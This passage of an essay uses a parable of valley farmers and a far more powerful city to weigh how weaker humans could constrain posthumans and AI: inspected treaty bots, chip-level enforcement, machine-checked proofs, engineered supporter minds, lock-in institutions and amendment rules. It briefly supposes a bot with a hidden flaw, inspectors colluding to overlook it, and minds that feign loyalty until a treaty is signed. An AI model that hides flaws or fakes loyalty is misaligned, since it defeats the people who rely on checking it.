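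Rivals of the city could inspect the bot on the farmers' behalf. If, again for illustration, five of them each had a 60 per cent chance of finding a hidden flaw and worked independently, all five would miss it only about 1 per cent of the time. The farmers would depend on what Bostrom and Shulman call trust chains, in which people who can't verify an AI rely on someone who can. The daughter who became posthuman could be a link in one. The inspectors would be no help if they all wanted part of the valley, because they could agree to overlook the flaw.

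Even a perfectly loyal guardian needs some way to make posthumans obey. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers building enforcement into AI chips. Under one kind of agreement, the chips only verify that each country is following the rules, and countries that break them face retaliation from the others. Under another, the chips enforce rules that the countries have agreed on. With verification alone, unenhanced humans would know that the posthumans had cheated but could do nothing about it. They need chips that block forbidden programs in nearly all of the posthumans' computers.

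A stronger party may also hesitate to build such devices. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) asks how the United States could credibly promise not to trample other countries if it had AI that made this easy. One suggestion is to write respect for sovereignty into the document that describes how an AI should behave, although current training methods do not always produce the behaviour described. The paper also warns that once a country can bind itself, adversaries may try to coerce it into particular commitments. The city might therefore refuse a treaty bot it would otherwise accept, for fear that every neighbour would demand one.

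Binding promises can also go badly wrong. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) warns that AI commitments may prevent people from changing course when the stakes are high and make extortion easier. A bot that cut the city's power whenever the city's machines entered the valley would deter an invasion, but it might also cut the power when the city sent boats to rescue farmers from a flood.

### What a weaker party can check

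Mathematics gives the farmers one way to check work that they can't understand. A formal proof consists of steps so small that a simple program called a proof checker can test each one mechanically. Kleppmann (2025) explains in *Prediction* that it doesn't matter if an AI writes nonsense, because the checker will reject it. The checker is a small program that people have verified, so even a very clever author would find it virtually impossible to get a false proof past it.

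AI has recently made such proofs much easier to produce. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports that the company's model Claude wrote a computer-checked proof of the theorem in 11 days. The proof is 13 million lines long. A person reading one line a second without sleeping would need five months to finish it, but nobody has to read it to know that it is right.

The same method works for software. According to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), Claude proved security properties of 123 widely used software libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. Each proof covers a particular test program built from one of the libraries, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). It shows that, for any input under 64 megabytes, the program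 will finish without crashing, misusing memory or failing one of its own internal checks. The proofs apply to a mathematical model of a certain processor and operating system, and they do not rule out other bugs in the libraries.

The farmers could therefore demand a proof from the city before accepting its software, and check the proof on a computer they trusted, perhaps one made before the power gap opened. But the proof would cover only what the farmers had managed to state exactly.

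| Promise | Can the farmers state it exactly? | What the city could still do |
|---|---|---|
| The dam's gates open only with the valley council's digital signature | Yes, as a property of the gate's software | Divert the river further upstream, or talk the council into signing |
| The gauge at the bridge never reads above 18°C | Yes, as a limit on a reading | Tamper with the gauge, or add a chemical that no gauge measures |
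| No city machine enters the valley | Only with a list of what counts as a machine | Send an engineered animal |
| Nobody harms a baseline human | No | Dispute what "harm" and "baseline human" mean |

"Protect baseline humans" is hard to state exactly because almost every word needs a definition. If protection means preventing deaths, the surest method is to lock everybody indoors. If it means respecting people's choices, someone has to decide when persuasion becomes manipulation. The order could define a baseline human exactly, as anyone on an official register, but whoever keeps the register would then decide whom the guardian protects. A proof about the guardian's program would also apply only within a model of the world, so the farmers could still be harmed if the model is wrong.

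Gaps in definitions cause trouble even in ordinary software. The specification for CompCert, a formally verified compiler (a program that translates code for a computer to run), left something out, and researchers found a bug caused by the omission. In Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude*, engineers report that the definitions and theorem statements were harder to write than the proofs. People had to check each definition against its intended meaning, and the engineers spent most of their time revising Claude's definitions until they were readable. The farmers could do some of the checking, because good definitions are short and clear. But they would struggle to notice a missing definition, which is what a cleverer opponent would look for.

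A treaty bot is useful because it can exercise judgement, but nobody knows how to define good judgement as a property that a checker could test. The farmers might get some judgement and some verification by putting a capable bot inside a simple program that they could verify. The bot would decide whether the tower spoils the ridge, and the program would stop it from rewriting the treaty, opening the dam or using more force than the parties had allowed. The bot could still make bad decisions, but the program would limit the damage.

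### Supporters by design

Shulman and Bostrom's plan is for a large majority of digital minds to support human rights and to design their successors to do the same. It needs neither an all-powerful guardian nor a limit on posthumans' abilities.

Shulman and Bostrom compare this plan with how people bring up children. Few people object when parents teach their children to respect their elders and their country's institutions, but many more would object if parents edited an embryo's genes to produce the same respect. Shulman and Bostrom cite Jürgen Habermas and Michael Sandel for the concern that such detailed control is wrong in itself, even if it is safe and the child turns out happy. A child can't argue with a decision made before she existed, as she could with a lesson. Habermas feared in *The Future of Human Nature* (2003) that she could never be her designer's equal or see herself as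 the sole author of her life. Sandel, in *The Case Against Perfection* (2007), objected to the parents' wish for mastery, which leaves them less open to a child they did not choose.

Shulman and Bostrom reply that programmers have to give a digital mind some preferences anyway. This answers Sandel's objection better than it answers Habermas's, because although someone must choose the preferences, a programmer could still choose to build a mind that questions its own loyalties.

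Their other reply is that a mild concern for humans need not cause a digital mind any inner conflict. But inner conflict is one way people discover that someone has treated them unfairly, and a mind without it might never find out.

Bostrom and Shulman don't treat engineered consent as sufficient. They also advise against making minds whose lives will probably be wretched, even if those minds would be glad to exist. That suggests judging the arrangement by the life it gives these minds as well as by their approval. Minds built to work for nothing would get a bad deal even if they welcomed it. Minds built to support the valley would give up perhaps one ten-thousandth of the world's resources and otherwise live as they pleased, which they might well have accepted without any engineering. The farmers can therefore defend creating these supporters without also defending the creation of minds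 that work for nothing.

Habermas's objection still matters for how long the support would last. Suppose every mind could reconsider its concern for humans as an adult, and 85 per cent kept it, the share of Amish children who join their parents' church. If nobody else took up the concern, its supporters would be a minority by the fifth generation. If the minds could not reconsider, the majority would last, but the minds would be much less like well-raised children.

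Designing supporters would also conflict with a safeguard that would help the farmers. Goldstein and Salib want political views to vary at random among new minds so that nobody can manufacture a voting bloc, which is what a supermajority built to be loyal would be. If the law made an exception to protect the valley, other factions would ask for one too. The farmers also couldn't easily tell whether the city had built real supporters or minds that would pretend to be loyal until the treaty was signed.

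### A settlement for a million years

Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022) that advanced AI could make an institution last for millions of years, and perhaps trillions. Human institutions drift because founders die and successors reinterpret what they wrote. A digital mind that understood the founders' goals could be stored and copied exactly, with error correction to repair damage. If the minds running the institution began to drift, they could wake a stored copy, ask it what the founders would have wanted, and correct themselves. Storing copies in many places would ensure that some survived a local disaster. If the institution also had uncontested economic and military power, no outsider could overthrow it.

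With permanent protection, the farmers would no longer risk losing the valley each time a fast-thinking city went through a political upheaval. Bostrom and Shulman likewise think that exact copies of committed minds could enforce minority rights or the renunciation of war, though they add that the same technique could preserve a tyranny.

Goldstein and Salib doubt that anyone would agree to such an institution. Nobody in history has had the dominance the argument assumes, and liberal democracies have elections, separate branches of government and individual rights partly to prevent it. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that groups with different values might make a bargain and have AIs enforce it. Goldstein and Salib reply that people already have contracts, laws and elections, which bind them to different degrees and for different lengths of time. They see no clear reason for the groups to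 choose an arrangement that binds them so strongly for so long.

The farmers have reason to want permanent protection, because contracts and elections protect people who can enforce the contracts or win the elections, and the farmers expect to lose both abilities. The city might accept a permanent promise about one valley in return for peace while the farmers still control something it needs, such as a dam. It has much less reason to accept a permanent constitution for everyone.

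Goldstein and Salib's argument about whether people *should* agree is stronger. Democracy lets voters remove bad rulers without bloodshed and reverse bad policies, and losers accept defeat because they expect another chance. Goldstein and Salib think this becomes more valuable in the far future, when people will know less about which policies work and mistakes could last longer. Bostrom and Shulman also warn against making many specific permanent choices early, especially any that might remove the will to reverse them. MacAskill's viatopia is motivated by a similar wish to keep options open.

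Some of the mistakes would hurt the farmers themselves. The founders might define baseline humans in a way that excludes anyone with an artificial heart, and a guardian that could never revise the definition would have to leave those people unprotected. People in the valley might become cruel to their children, while the guardian kept out everybody who tried to help the children. Or people might discover that cows suffer far more than anyone had supposed, after the order had guaranteed dairy farming for a million years.

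### Rules for changing the rules

A settlement that people can amend is less vulnerable to its founders' mistakes but more vulnerable to the city. How much more vulnerable depends on who has to agree to an amendment.

| Amendment rule | Could the city change the settlement alone? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Three-quarters of all voters | Yes | The farmers have almost no votes |
| Nobody may ever amend it | No | Mistakes are permanent |
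| The farmers and the city must both agree | No | Either side can block a necessary repair |
| Anyone may propose new protections, but only the farmers may give one up | No | Protections pile up at the city's expense |
| Both sides must agree twice, 25 years apart | No | Too slow for an emergency |

Some constitutions put a few principles beyond amendment. Germany's Basic Law forbids any amendment that would affect the principle of human dignity or abolish the federal system. But the Basic Law itself lapses if the German people freely adopt a new constitution, which could end this ban too. The farmers could make one or two promises unamendable, such as that nobody may kill them or alter their minds by force. They would be unwise to do the same for the definition of a baseline human or the list of forbidden machines, because both will need revision.

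For everything else, the best starting point is to require both sides to agree to any change, because the settlement then continues if they can't. If it instead expired unless both sides renewed it, the city could end the farmers' protection by declining to sign. The city also needs some defence against unreasonable refusals. An independent court could let it change a rule that no longer protected anyone, provided the farmers kept something of equal value to them.

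The farmers would vote twice, 25 years apart, because their consent means little if the city can talk them into anything. By the second vote, the effect of a clever campaign may have worn off, and many of the voters will have been children during the first. A mind running at a thousand times human speed would experience the delay as 25,000 years, so it would suit only changes that weaken the valley's basic protections. In an emergency such as an epidemic, the guardian could suspend a rule for a few months, after which it would return automatically.

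Somebody also has to enforce the amendment rule. The Kiowa's treaty required the signatures of three-quarters of the adult men, but Congress decided for itself whether to honor that requirement. A machine-checked proof could help a great deal here, because a rule like "accept no new instructions without valid signatures from two-thirds of the registered farmers" can be stated exactly, unlike "protect baseline humans." The farmers could check for themselves that the guardian's software obeyed this rule, even if they understood nothing else about the software.

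Such a rule could still fail if the valley emptied. If only three farmers remained, two could sign away everything the order protected, and the city could afford to pay them a lot to do it. The settlement could prevent this by also requiring the consent of baseline humans elsewhere once the valley's population fell below, say, 5,000.
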